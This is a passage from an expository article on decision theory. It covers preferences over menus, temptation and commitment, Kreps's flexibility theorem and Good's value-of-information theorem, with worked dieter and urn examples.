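# Preferences over menus, temptation and the value of commitment

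## What does it mean to rank menus?

In decision theory, a menu is a set of options from which an agent, usually a person, will choose later. For example, someone who decides at noon where to have dinner picks a menu, then picks a dish from it that evening. The theory of preferences over menus is about the first choice. People sometimes pay to keep options open, as when they buy a refundable ticket. They also sometimes give up options on purpose, as when they put money into an account that stays locked until Christmas. The second behavior is more puzzling, because nobody has to take an option just because it is there.

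### The two-period problem

The usual set-up has two periods. The agent picks a menu in the first period and one option from that menu in the second. It consumes nothing until the second period, so the first decision matters only through its effect on the second. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the example of a person who decides where to eat in the morning, before getting hungry, and decides what to eat at lunchtime, when hungry.

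Curly brackets list what is on a menu, so {salad, burger} is a restaurant that serves those two dishes. A menu with one option, such as {salad}, is a singleton menu. Choosing a singleton menu in the morning determines what the agent eats at lunch, so an agent that ranks singleton menus is ranking the meals themselves, before appetite can influence the ranking.

In a running example from Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Preference for Commitment*, a dieter chooses among restaurants that serve some or all of three dishes. Each dish has two numbers attached.

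| Dish | Commitment utility u | Temptation utility v |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 |
| Fish | 2 | 1 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 |

The u column represents her ranking of singleton menus. If she has to commit to a lunch in the morning, she prefers salad to fish and fish to a burger. The v column measures how strongly each dish tempts her once she is at the table, where the burger tempts her most, then the fish, then the salad. For now, we need only u.

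A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the agent prefers whichever has the higher number. By this definition alone, utilities of 4, 2 and 1 for salad, fish and a burger are equivalent to 100, 99 and 3, because both sets give the same ranking. To give the gaps between the numbers a meaning, decision theorists use lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and an expected-utility agent ranks lotteries by that sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this way of measuring utility with holiday destinations, but it also applies to the dieter's lunch. Suppose a lottery gives her salad with probability 1/3 and a burger with probability 2/3. Its expected utility is (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) =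 2, the same as that of fish. This means that in the morning she would be indifferent between the lottery and fish for certain, so fish is a third of the way from burger to salad on her utility scale.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. If we doubled every number in the u column and added 7, the numbers would still describe the same woman. So it is not meaningful to say that salad is "twice as good" as fish, or to conclude that she and another person like salad equally because both have a 4 for it.

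The example also assumes, as Dean puts it, that there is no temptation when choosing between menus, only when choosing from them. This is more plausible if she chooses the restaurant after breakfast than if she chooses at one o'clock, standing between the two restaurants and smelling the frying. If temptation also affected her choice of restaurant, that choice could not serve as the calm judgement against which to compare her lunch.

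### Flexibility and commitment

An agent has a preference for flexibility if adding options to a menu never makes the menu worse for the agent and sometimes makes it strictly better. An agent has a preference for commitment if removing options from some menu makes that menu strictly better for the agent. For example, a dieter has a preference for commitment if they would rather go to a restaurant with the menu {salad, fish} than to one with {salad, fish, burger}.

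Anyone who likes salad best has a preference for flexibility in this sense, since she ranks {salad, burger} above {burger}, and explaining that ranking requires no new theory. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, was interested in the case where two menus combined are strictly better than either alone. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, illustrate the usual reading of such a preference with a diner who does not yet know whether she will want salad or steak in the evening. She may prefer {salad, steak} to both {salad} and {steak} because she expects to find out which she wants before she chooses.

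A preference for flexibility must hold for every pair of menus in which one contains the other, whereas a single pair is enough to establish a preference for commitment. So by these definitions, someone who wants to keep the steak and remove the burger has a preference for commitment but not for flexibility, although in everyday speech she wants a bit of both.

### What an observer can learn from the morning

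Choices among menus can reveal a temptation that doesn't show in what people eat. Suppose two people go to the same restaurant every day and always order the burger. One likes burgers, and the other wishes he ate salad but gives in. Their orders don't distinguish them, because one utility function with the burger at the top fits both records. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, a survey of the field, use a case of this kind to explain what choices among menus add. If both people choose a restaurant in the morning, the one who likes burgers has no reason to avoid a place that serves them, while the one who gives in will go to the salad bar if he can.

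The same method distinguishes between two people whose meals look identical to an observer. Both order salad, but one may not care for burgers, while the other has to resist one throughout lunch. If the second person strictly prefers {salad} to {salad, burger} even though he would eat salad either way, then having the burger on the menu makes him worse off.

Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that if an agent has steady tastes and no temptations, the utility of the best item on a menu determines the menu's value, so there is no need to study both the choice of a menu and the later choice from it. Menu rankings are worth collecting to the extent that people depart from this pattern.

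Another way to detect temptation is to ask a person the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. For example, we could ask the dieter in the morning what she would like for lunch, then ask again at lunchtime. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a large body of experiments on such choice reversals, mostly with sums of money at different dates. A reversal suggests temptation, but it doesn't show whether the person minds having the option to switch. Someone who planned on salad might switch to soup because the day turned cold, and in the morning she would have been glad to keep that option. Her ranking of menus distinguishes her from the dieter, since she prefers {salad, soup} to {salad}, while the dieter prefers {salad} to {salad, burger}.

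Even so, a menu ranking shows only that an agent wants an option gone, not why. Temptation is one explanation, and the numbers v in the table are part of it. Another diner might avoid the longer menu because she hates making decisions.

### Agents who foresee their choices and agents who do not

The inference from "avoids the burger restaurant" to "is tempted by burgers" also runs through the dieter's beliefs about herself. She has to know that she will be tempted. Writers on choice over time distinguish three ways of handling a plan that one's later self may not want to follow:

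- A naive agent expects its later choices to be better, by its present ranking, than they will be.
- A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and ranks menus accordingly.
- A resolute agent carries out its earlier plan even when it would now choose otherwise.

Suppose the nearest restaurant serves all three dishes and the dieter is inclined to order a burger whenever she can. The salad bar is a long walk away, which lowers her utility by half a unit. The naive dieter goes to the nearest restaurant expecting to have a salad worth 4, but ends up with a burger worth 1. The sophisticated dieter predicts that she would order the burger there, so she walks to the salad bar and gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The resolute dieter goes to the nearest restaurant and orders the salad as she planned, which gives her the full 4, counting only u.

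The classic example is Ulysses and the sirens, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ulysses would most like to sail past unbound, hear the song and go home. A naive Ulysses tries to do that and stays on the island for good. A sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him to Ithaca.

Resoluteness looks like the best of the three, but philosophers disagree about whether it is coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing against one's own preferences to honour a plan seems to contradict what a preference is. If the dieter cares about keeping her word to herself, that concern is among her preferences at lunchtime, so she is not choosing against them when she orders the salad. Defenders of resolute choice may instead mean that the agent is not really free to decide again when the later "choice" arrives.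 The Encyclopedia treats the sophisticated approach as the rational one, and the standard temptation models of menu choice likewise assume that the agent knows what it will do.

Sophistication is much less safe as a description of people. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded subjects' valuations as well as their decisions. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. Naivety makes it harder to infer temptation from menu rankings. A fully naive dieter thinks she will order the salad whatever else is on offer, so she sees no harm in the burger being there. In the morning, she ranks menus just like someone who isn't tempted by burgers.

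### Where the theory came from

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes, provided nothing has happened that the plan did not allow for. The modern study of agents who fail this test starts with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which supposes that people give a future pleasure less weight the further off it is. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it, and she can have a reward of 6 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 11. On day 0 the two are worth 6/11 and 10/12 to her, or about 0.55 and 0.83, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 they are worth 6 and 5, so she takes the smaller one, even though she has learned nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a person who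 always means to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence.

Strotz showed that, within his model, weights rule out such conflicts between plan and conduct only if each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant k, so that a reward t days away has weight k^t. The weight of day 11 relative to day 10 is then always k, so a person never needs to revise a decision between the two days. Strotz saw no reason why people should be born with weights of this form.

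People who do not notice their own inconsistency become what Strotz called spendthrifts. Those who notice it can either precommit, by removing future options or attaching a penalty to them, or plan consistently, by choosing the best plan that they will actually follow. As an example of precommitment, Strotz mentions that he had his nine-month salary paid over twelve months even though he could have used the interest. His explanation for why precommitment is not more common is that people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so will also pay to keep a wider range of choice.

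In 1979 Kreps made the menu itself, which he called an opportunity set, the thing that an agent ranks. He showed that an agent with a preference for flexibility can behave as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer used his menus to study Strotz's problem.

In Strotz's account, a dieter wants burgers off the lunch menu because her preferences will change between morning and lunchtime, and she wants to restrict the choices of a later self who disagrees with her. "Temptation and Self-Control" (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) explains the same wish without any change in preferences. In the morning and at lunch alike, she dislikes having to eat her salad within reach of a burger. She is dynamically consistent and still wants the burger off the menu, so a preference for commitment does not by itself prove dynamic inconsistency.

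### Mixing menus

Gul and Pesendorfer let the options on a menu be lotteries, an idea they credit to an early version of a paper by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. This makes it possible to average two menus, much as one averages two numbers. For menus A and B and a probability α, the mixture αA + (1 − α)B is the menu of every lottery that gives some option from A with probability α and some option from B with probability 1 − α.

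Let A be {salad, burger}, let B be {fish}, and let α be one half. The mixture has two options: a coin toss between salad and fish, and a coin toss between a burger and fish. The diner orders before the coin lands, so in effect she chooses what she will have from A if the coin selects A. If B were {fish, burger}, the mixture would have four options, one for each pair of orders she could place, and one of the four would give her a burger whichever way the coin landed.

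Mixtures matter because most of the later results depend on an axiom called independence. It requires that if an agent prefers menu A to menu B, mixing each with a third menu C in the same proportion doesn't change that ranking. For singleton menus, this is ordinary expected-utility arithmetic. If the dieter's utilities are 4 for salad, 2 for fish and 1 for burger, she prefers {salad} to {burger}. She still prefers the salad mixture after each is mixed evenly with {fish}, because its utility is 3 and the burger mixture's is 1.5.

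The axiom requires more for larger menus, and Gul and Pesendorfer justify it in two steps. First, suppose the coin lands before the dieter sits down and determines whether she gets C or the menu she picked. The chance of getting C is the same whichever menu she picked, so it should not affect her preference between A and B. Second, she must not care whether the coin lands before or after she orders.

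That indifference to timing is the more doubtful step for someone who is subject to temptation. Suppose she prefers {salad} to {salad, burger}, and mix each menu evenly with {fish}. The first mixture offers only a coin toss between salad and fish, while the second also offers a coin toss between a burger and fish. Independence requires her to strictly prefer the first. She will if half a chance of a burger tempts her half as much as a burger does. If a burger tempts her only when it is certain, she will be indifferent between the two mixtures, and the axiom fails.

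## Why does a consistent agent never gain by losing options?

Suppose burgers do not tempt the dieter. She wants salad in the morning and still wants it at lunchtime, so she orders the dish with the highest u from any menu. The menu {salad, fish, burger} is then worth 4 to her. Removing the burger does not help her, because {salad, fish} is also worth 4. Removing the salad lowers the menu's value by 2.

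The general proof is short. Let B be a menu contained in a larger menu A.

1. The agent will choose the option with the highest u from whichever menu it has, and it knows this in advance.
2. Each menu is therefore worth the utility of its best option. In symbols, U(A) = max u(x), where x ranges over the options in A.
3. The best option in B is also in A, and is worth the same there. So the best option in A is at least as good, and U(A) ≥ U(B).

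The larger menu is strictly better only if it adds something better than everything in B. Otherwise the extra options make no difference.

### Kreps's axiom

An observer who sees only how an agent ranks menus can check whether the ranking fits this pattern by testing an axiom that Kreps introduced. The axiom says that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then A and B combined are exactly as good as A. Someone who prefers {salad} to {burger} must therefore be indifferent between {salad} and {salad, burger}. The tempted dieter violates the axiom by preferring {salad} to {salad, burger}.

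The axiom implies that every finite menu is exactly as good as its best option. Suppose the agent ranks {salad} above {fish} and {fish} above {burger}. Since {salad} is at least as good as {fish}, the axiom makes {salad, fish} exactly as good as {salad}. That makes {salad, fish} better than {burger}, so by the axiom again, {salad, fish, burger} is also exactly as good as {salad}. We can build any finite menu this way, starting with its best option and adding the others one at a time.

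When the options are lotteries, the theorem needs three more axioms. The agent must rank all menus without cycles, the ranking must not jump when a menu changes slightly, and independence must hold. Gul and Pesendorfer observe that an agent that satisfies these and Kreps's axiom values each menu at max u(x), where u is an expected-utility function. The converse also holds, so the axioms describe the standard agent exactly.

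This covers only the first period. Lipman and Pesendorfer link the later choice to the menu ranking with a condition they call sophistication. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, the agent must later prefer that option to everything else on the menu. For example, an agent that ranks {salad, fish} above {fish} must later order the salad. With this condition, the agent's later choices maximise the same u that underlies its menu ranking, unless it is indifferent among all menus.

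Kreps's axiom is stronger than the claim that losing options never helps. It also rules out strictly preferring a combined menu to both of its parts, and an agent waiting for news may well have that preference.

### Learning something before choosing

Suppose there is a one-half probability that the day turns cold, and the dieter will find out before lunch whether it has. Soup is worth 6 to her on a cold day and 2 on a warm one, and salad is worth 4 on either. In the morning, the menus {salad} and {soup} are each worth 4. The menu {salad, soup} is worth (1/2 × 6) + (1/2 × 4) = 5, because she will have soup if it is cold and salad if it is warm.

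This ranking violates Kreps's axiom, but she still can't gain by losing an option. We only need to run the proof once for each kind of weather. On a cold day the best option on a larger menu is at least as good as the best on a smaller one, and the same is true on a warm day. So it is also true of the average. If P(s) is the probability of learning s, and u(x|s) is the expected utility of x given s, then

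U(A) = Σ P(s) × max u(x|s),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might learn, and enlarging A can't lower any term of the sum.

More information can help her even if the menu stays fixed at {salad, soup}. She can expect a utility of 4 if she has to order in the morning, but 5 if she can look out of the window first. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision for any expected-utility agent.

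Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Each is correct relative to its evidence, so why bet on the basis of the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's answer. An agent that decides now must pick one act for every possible result of an observation, so the value of deciding now is the maximum of an average:

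max Σ P(s) × u(x|s).

An agent that waits can pick the best act for each result, so it gets the average of the maxima, which is the formula for U(A) above. This average is never smaller than what the agent would get by choosing before it learns the result, because an agent that waits could still pick the same act for every result. The two are equal if a single act is best for every result.

Good's theorem is the menu theorem applied to plans instead of dishes. Without the window, the dieter has two plans, salad and soup. With it she has four, since she can also plan on soup if it is cold and salad if it is warm, or the reverse. Free information therefore gives her a longer menu that still includes the original two plans.

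Good was not the first to prove it. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence that leaves the agent unsure of what it has seen, for example when the dieter glimpses the sky through a dirty window and becomes only fairly confident that it is cold outside.

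### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs at least five assumptions, and there are ordinary cases in which each of them is false.

- The agent has the same utility function at both times. Suppose the dieter will instead order whatever v ranks highest. She will have fish from {salad, fish} and a burger from {salad, fish, burger}. She no longer picks the best option by u, so step 1 fails, and by u the menus are worth 2 and 1. Losing the burger gains her 1.
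- The agent correctly foresees its later choice. If she would in fact order the salad but is afraid that she wouldn't, she will pay to avoid a perfectly safe restaurant. This also breaks step 1, because she doesn't know what she will choose. The naive dieter makes the opposite mistake, so her menu ranking is a poor guide to what she will get.
- Choosing is free. Suppose it costs her 0.1 to consider each dish. Then {salad} is worth 3.9 and {salad, fish, burger} is worth 3.7, so a menu is no longer worth the utility of its best option, as step 2 claims.
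- An option is worth the same whatever else is on the menu. Step 3 fails if salad eaten within reach of a burger is worse than salad eaten in peace. Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted agent departs from the proof here, even though she is dynamically consistent, and so does someone who will regret the dishes she passed up.
- Nobody else reacts to the menu. If a longer menu changes what other people do, the same option may lead to a different outcome, and step 3 fails again.

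Good's theorem has similar weak points. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms notes that the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. He imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he would rather not run the experiment. The observation must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but uses it up by lighting it to check.

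The assumption about an option's worth is substantive and can fail. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would rather read the novel and can first find out who the villain is. Finding out would spoil the novel, so she prefers to choose uninformed. Counting the spoiled novel as a different option from the unspoiled one keeps the theorem true, but the theorem then no longer covers this case, because the informed menu doesn't contain the uninformed one. The same applies to salad. If "salad with a burger refused" is a separate option from "salad", then {salad, burger} doesn't really contain everything in {salad}, and the proof doesn't show which menu is better.

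### When a rival can see the menu

Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 5 if a rival stays out. If the rival enters, the firm earns 2 by accommodating it (sharing the market) and 0 by fighting a price war. The rival would profit from entering if the firm accommodated it but would lose money in a price war.

With both responses available, the firm will accommodate an entrant, since that earns it 2 rather than 0. The rival expects this and enters. But if the firm makes accommodation impossible, perhaps by signing contracts that oblige it to undercut any competitor, and the rival knows this, then entering would certainly start a price war. The rival therefore stays out and the firm earns 5. The firm gains 3 by giving up the response it would have chosen.

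The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of move famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argues that a party to a conflict can gain by visibly giving up some of its own options.

This is a preference for commitment as defined here, but it isn't temptation. The firm's ranking of outcomes never changes, and accommodating an entrant is not a lapse it would want to prevent for its own sake. The firm gains only because the shorter menu changes the rival's decision. If we hold that decision fixed, the benchmark theorem still holds. The longer menu is worth 2 and the shorter one 0 if the rival has entered, and both are worth 5 if it has stayed out.

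We can tell the two motives apart by imagining that the option is removed in secret. The firm would lose, because the rival would enter anyway and the firm would have to fight, earning 0 instead of 2. The tempted dieter gains from the burger's absence whether or not anyone else knows about it.

Someone who predicts the agent's behavior can have the same effect as a rival who watches it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had performed the act, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms supposes that the agent may first look inside, and that the predictor is just as accurate about agents who are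 offered a look. An agent that follows evidential decision theory will refuse to look, because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. So Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory.

Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, does not avoid every such case. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reliable predictor who has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The agent thinks the two equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and takes the black box. But before looking, it thinks there is only an even chance that the black box holds the $1, so it values the plan to look at $0.50. It therefore expects to do better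 by not looking, even though the weather outside has nothing to do with the boxes.

### When the odds are unknown

An agent can also want fewer options when it has no cravings and no one else is involved. Many people dislike bets with unknown probabilities, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, gives an example with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other sixty are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball. If it is green, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball is not green, then bets on amber or blue and wins 1 if the bet is right.

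Siniscalchi's cautious agent values a bet at its expected prize under the least favourable mix. When it learns something, it updates the probabilities for each possible mix separately, then values the bet under whichever is now least favourable.

| Bet | Value before the draw | Value after hearing "not green" |
|---|---|---|
| Amber | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 2/3 | 0 |

A plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green. Exactly sixty balls are, so the chance is 2/3 whatever the mix. A plan to bet on amber wins if the ball is amber or green, and the chance is only 1/3 if the urn has no green balls. Before the draw, the agent therefore wants to bet on blue. Once it hears that the ball is not green, a bet on blue has no chance of winning in the worst case, where the urn has no blue balls. A bet on amber still has a 1/3 chance in its worst case, where the urn has sixty blue balls. So the agent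 now wants to bet on amber.

A sophisticated agent foresees this switch. In advance, it values keeping both bets open at 1/3 and being bound to bet on blue at 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to have the amber bet removed, even though it knows it will want that bet back if the ball isn't green.

The agent would also turn down free information. If it had to bet before hearing anything about the ball, it would bet on blue and expect 2/3, but if it were told first, it would expect only 1/3. Siniscalchi explains such refusals as a trade-off between information and commitment. Staying ignorant holds the agent to the blue bet, and if it could bind itself to that bet by contract, it would have no reason to avoid the information.

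The agent values the prize the same throughout and has perfect foresight. Step 1 of the proof still fails, because the agent's later choice is not the best one by its earlier ranking. This can't happen to an expected-utility agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way. If such an agent thinks blue is more likely than amber before the draw, it still thinks so after hearing that the ball is not green.

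Savage's sure-thing principle underlies this. If two bets pay the same in some event, the size of that payment should not affect which one the agent prefers. Both bets here pay 1 on green. If they both paid 0 on green, the cautious agent would prefer amber even before the draw, valuing it at 1/3 and blue at 0. The prize on green makes blue attractive because it turns an unknown number of winning balls into a known sixty. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg reported that this pattern of preferences was the most common.

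The result can also arise when the odds are known. Siniscalchi constructs a similar reversal with 100 numbered balls, all equally likely, for an agent that distorts known probabilities when it evaluates a bet. He regards such conflicts between plan and later choice as normal for agents that depart from expected utility.

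## When are more options strictly better?

In the soup example, the dieter preferred {salad, soup} to either dish alone because she would see the weather before ordering. An observer who knows about the weather can explain that ranking. Kreps looked for an explanation that works when the observer doesn't know what the agent is waiting to find out.

Suppose an agent will have one of two tastes tomorrow, each with probability one half. There are two options, a and b.

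| Option | Worth under the first taste | Worth under the second taste | Value of the singleton menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If the agent learns its taste before choosing from {a, b}, it will take a under the first taste and b under the second. The menu is then worth (1/2 × 10) + (1/2 × 8) = 9, more than either option alone.

### Kreps's theorem

Kreps worked with a finite set of options and no lotteries. His theorem needs three axioms.

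- The agent ranks all menus without cycles.
- A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
- If adding some options to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it does not improve that one either.

An option c that is worth 6 under the first taste and 0 under the second illustrates the third axiom. The agent never needs c when it has a, so {a, c} is exactly as good as {a}. The axiom then requires {a, b, c} to be exactly as good as {a, b}. This is reasonable if the agent is only waiting to learn its taste, because a is better than c under the first taste whatever else is on the menu.

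A ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is some list of tastes for which

V(A) = Σ max U(x, s),

where the sum runs over the tastes s and x ranges over the options in A. The formula has no probabilities because the utilities absorb them. In the example, U is 5 for a under the first taste and 4 for b under the second.

The theorem guarantees that a list of tastes exists, but there may be many. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with an agent that always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. With salad, soup and steak as the options, either of these lists produces that ranking:

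| Dish | First list: tastes 1, 2, 3 | Second list: tastes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Soup | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Steak | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first list and 3, 5 and 6 under the second, so both lists rank larger menus higher. Yet the lists have no taste in common, because every taste in the first has a tie between two dishes and no taste in the second does. We therefore shouldn't assume that either list is the agent's own view of what it might want.

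### What lotteries add

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, one menu has two options, salad and a coin toss between soup and steak. Adding a coin toss between salad and soup leaves the menu's value at 5 under the first list. Under the second list, it raises the value from 4.5 to 5, because the new lottery is worth 1.5 under taste 2 and the best of the old options was worth 1. An observer can therefore tell the lists apart by checking whether the agent wants the extra lottery.

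More generally, if the agent would rank lotteries by expected utility under each possible taste, the agent's ranking of menus determines which tastes affect that ranking. Dekel and colleagues call this set of tastes the subjective state space. It is unique if finite and essentially unique if infinite. If the ranking of menus also satisfies independence, a menu's value is a weighted sum of the highest utility it offers under each taste.

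Dekel and colleagues mainly wanted to model unforeseen contingencies. Someone may know that she has overlooked something without being able to say what, and keep extra options for that reason. Their theorem describes her as if she had a complete list of the tastes she might later have, even though she has no list of the events that would produce them. They take no position on whether she really foresees those tastes.

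The ranking doesn't reveal how likely each taste is, because a rare but intense taste can affect it in the same way as a common but mild one. In the example, both tastes had probability 1/2. Suppose instead that the first has probability 1/5 and makes a worth 25, while the second has probability 4/5 and makes b worth 5. Then a alone is still worth 1/5 × 25 = 5, b alone 4/5 × 5 = 4, and the two together 9. Every menu of these options, or of lotteries over them, has the same value in both cases, because a probability enters the sum only when multiplied by a utility.

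As a remedy, Dekel and colleagues suggest including something the agent values equally under every taste, such as money. Suppose a dollar is always worth 1, and compare {$15} with {a, $15}. If a is worth at most 10, the agent always takes the money, so adding a makes no difference. If a is worth 25 with probability 1/5, adding it raises the menu's value from 15 to (1/5 × 25) + (4/5 × 15) = 17.

A second remedy uses news that the observer can see too. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, lets the ranking of menus depend on such news. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) gives a formula in which the news changes the probabilities of the tastes but not the utilities. Suppose some piece of news raises the value of {a} from 5 to 8 and lowers that of {b} from 4 to 1.6. The first taste must have become 1.6 times as likely and the second 0.4 times as likely. Since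 the probabilities sum to 1 both before and after, the first taste must have gone from 1/2 to 4/5. (A third remedy is to watch what the agent later chooses, as Ahn and Sarver do.)

Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected the original theorems in two ways in a corrigendum to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. First, a weak form of independence has to cover indifference as well as strict preference. Second, the original continuity axiom, which only rules out sudden jumps in a menu's value, was too weak to guarantee a weighted sum. The corrigendum gives a ranking that adds up infinitely many tastes and subtracts a very similar taste for each one. The pairs nearly cancel, so the total is finite and never jumps, but the weights add up to infinity and no proper weighted sum exists.

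The missing axiom, L continuity, limits how fast a menu's value can change. It requires the values of any two menus to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the menus. The original theorem holds without this axiom if the agent has finitely many tastes or never minds extra options, so none of the examples here depend on it.

### Tastes that count against a menu

Kreps's second axiom rules out a preference for commitment. Dekel and colleagues drop it, which allows some tastes to have negative weights. The agent will later want whichever option on the menu best satisfies such a taste, but when it ranks menus, it prefers those that satisfy the taste less, other things equal.

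Let a be salad and b be steak, and suppose the agent also expects a craving under which a burger is worth 3 and the other dishes 0. The burger is worth nothing under the two ordinary tastes. If the craving has a weight of −1, then

- {salad, steak} is worth 9 − 0 = 9,
- {salad, steak, burger} is worth 9 − 3 = 6.

An agent can strictly prefer to keep both salad and steak on the menu and also strictly prefer to have the burger removed. An agent may have any number of positive and negative tastes, and Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control model is the case with one of each.

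Lotteries matter even more here than they did for flexibility. Dekel and colleagues show that without lotteries, the same taste may need a positive weight in one account of a ranking and a negative weight in another, so an observer could not tell which tastes the agent wants to guard against. With lotteries and independence, the weight on every taste that matters has a definite sign.

Dekel and colleagues mention temptation, strategic reasons, and the difficulty of thinking about long menus as possible reasons for a negative sign. The third fits their framework badly, because one of their axioms requires the agent not to care whether she may also randomise over the options on a menu. If considering each option lowers the dieter's utility by 0.1, she will care a great deal, because allowing randomisation would add infinitely many lotteries between salad and fish to the menu {salad, fish}.

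### Inferring what an agent expects to learn

So far the agent has learned its taste completely and at no cost. An observer can also use menu rankings to infer how much an agent expects to learn. Suppose the agent's tastes are fixed, option a pays 10 if it rains, and option b pays 8 if it stays dry, with rain and dry weather equally likely. The observer knows the payoffs and can therefore separate the stakes from the probabilities. The menu {a, b} is worth 5 to an agent that will learn nothing before it chooses and 9 to one that will know the weather. With a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, it is worth (1/2 × 8) + (1/2 × 6.4) = 7.2.

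In *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (2014), Dillenberger and co-authors showed that an agent's ranking of such menus reveals the whole range of beliefs it expects to hold when it chooses, and how likely each one is. A single menu is not enough, because a value of 7.2 for {a, b} also fits an agent that will learn the weather for certain with probability 0.55 and otherwise learn nothing. The two agents differ in whether they benefit from adding a to a menu that contains only a safe option worth 9. The agent with the forecast is never more than 80 percent sure of rain, so a is never worth more than 8 to it and it gains nothing from the addition. The other agent will sometimes be certain of rain and choose a, which is then worth 10, so it prefers the longer menu.

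Information often costs money or effort, and the agent may decide how much of it to get. Economists call this rational inattention. The value of a menu is then the most the agent can get from it after subtracting the cost of what it learns. Suppose the agent values {a, b} at 8.2 but would get 9 from it if it knew the weather at no cost. Knowing the weather must then cost at least the difference, 0.8, because if it cost less, the agent would buy it and end up with more than 8.2. The cost may be higher, since the agent may have chosen a less costly forecast instead. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) sets out a 2017 result by de Oliveira and co-authors that the cost of any piece of information is exactly the largest such difference over all menus.

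Costly information can break Kreps's third axiom. Suppose the cost of information is proportional to how far it moves the agent's beliefs from even odds, and knowing the weather for certain costs 0.6. A bet on either rain or dry weather pays 1 if right and loses 2 if wrong. The agent may always decline to bet.

- With only the bet on rain available, knowing the weather would earn 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. That is less than it costs, so the agent declines and gets 0. The same goes for the bet on dry weather.
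- With both bets available, knowing the weather earns 1 for certain. The agent pays the 0.6 and keeps 0.4.

Neither bet has any value by itself, but adding one to a menu that already contains the other makes the menu better. No list of tastes could produce this ranking, even though the agent never minds having more options.

de Oliveira and Mensch use a similar example to show what one of their axioms excludes. The axiom says that if two menus are each exactly as good as the part they share, combining them brings no improvement. A second axiom requires that for every menu there be a single option exactly as good as the whole menu, and that adding this option to the menu not improve it. Together the two axioms hold exactly when each belief the agent might end up with has a price, the cost of information is the average of those prices, and the prices are smooth enough. The example fails on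 smoothness, because even the smallest move away from even odds costs something in proportion to its size. If small moves were nearly free, the agent would buy a little information for either bet alone, provided the bet were close to worth taking.

### A saver who expects both news and temptation

Someone deciding how much to save may want flexibility in case of an expensive emergency, but also commitment because she knows she will be tempted to spend. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out which options such a person should leave herself.

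In this model, a saver divides a sum between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Before she decides, she learns θ, a taste shock that averages 1 and is high when she has good reason to spend now. Before learning θ, she wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k). When the time comes to choose, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead, where β is at most 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation. Nobody else can observe θ, so she can't sign a contract that releases extra money only in a real emergency.

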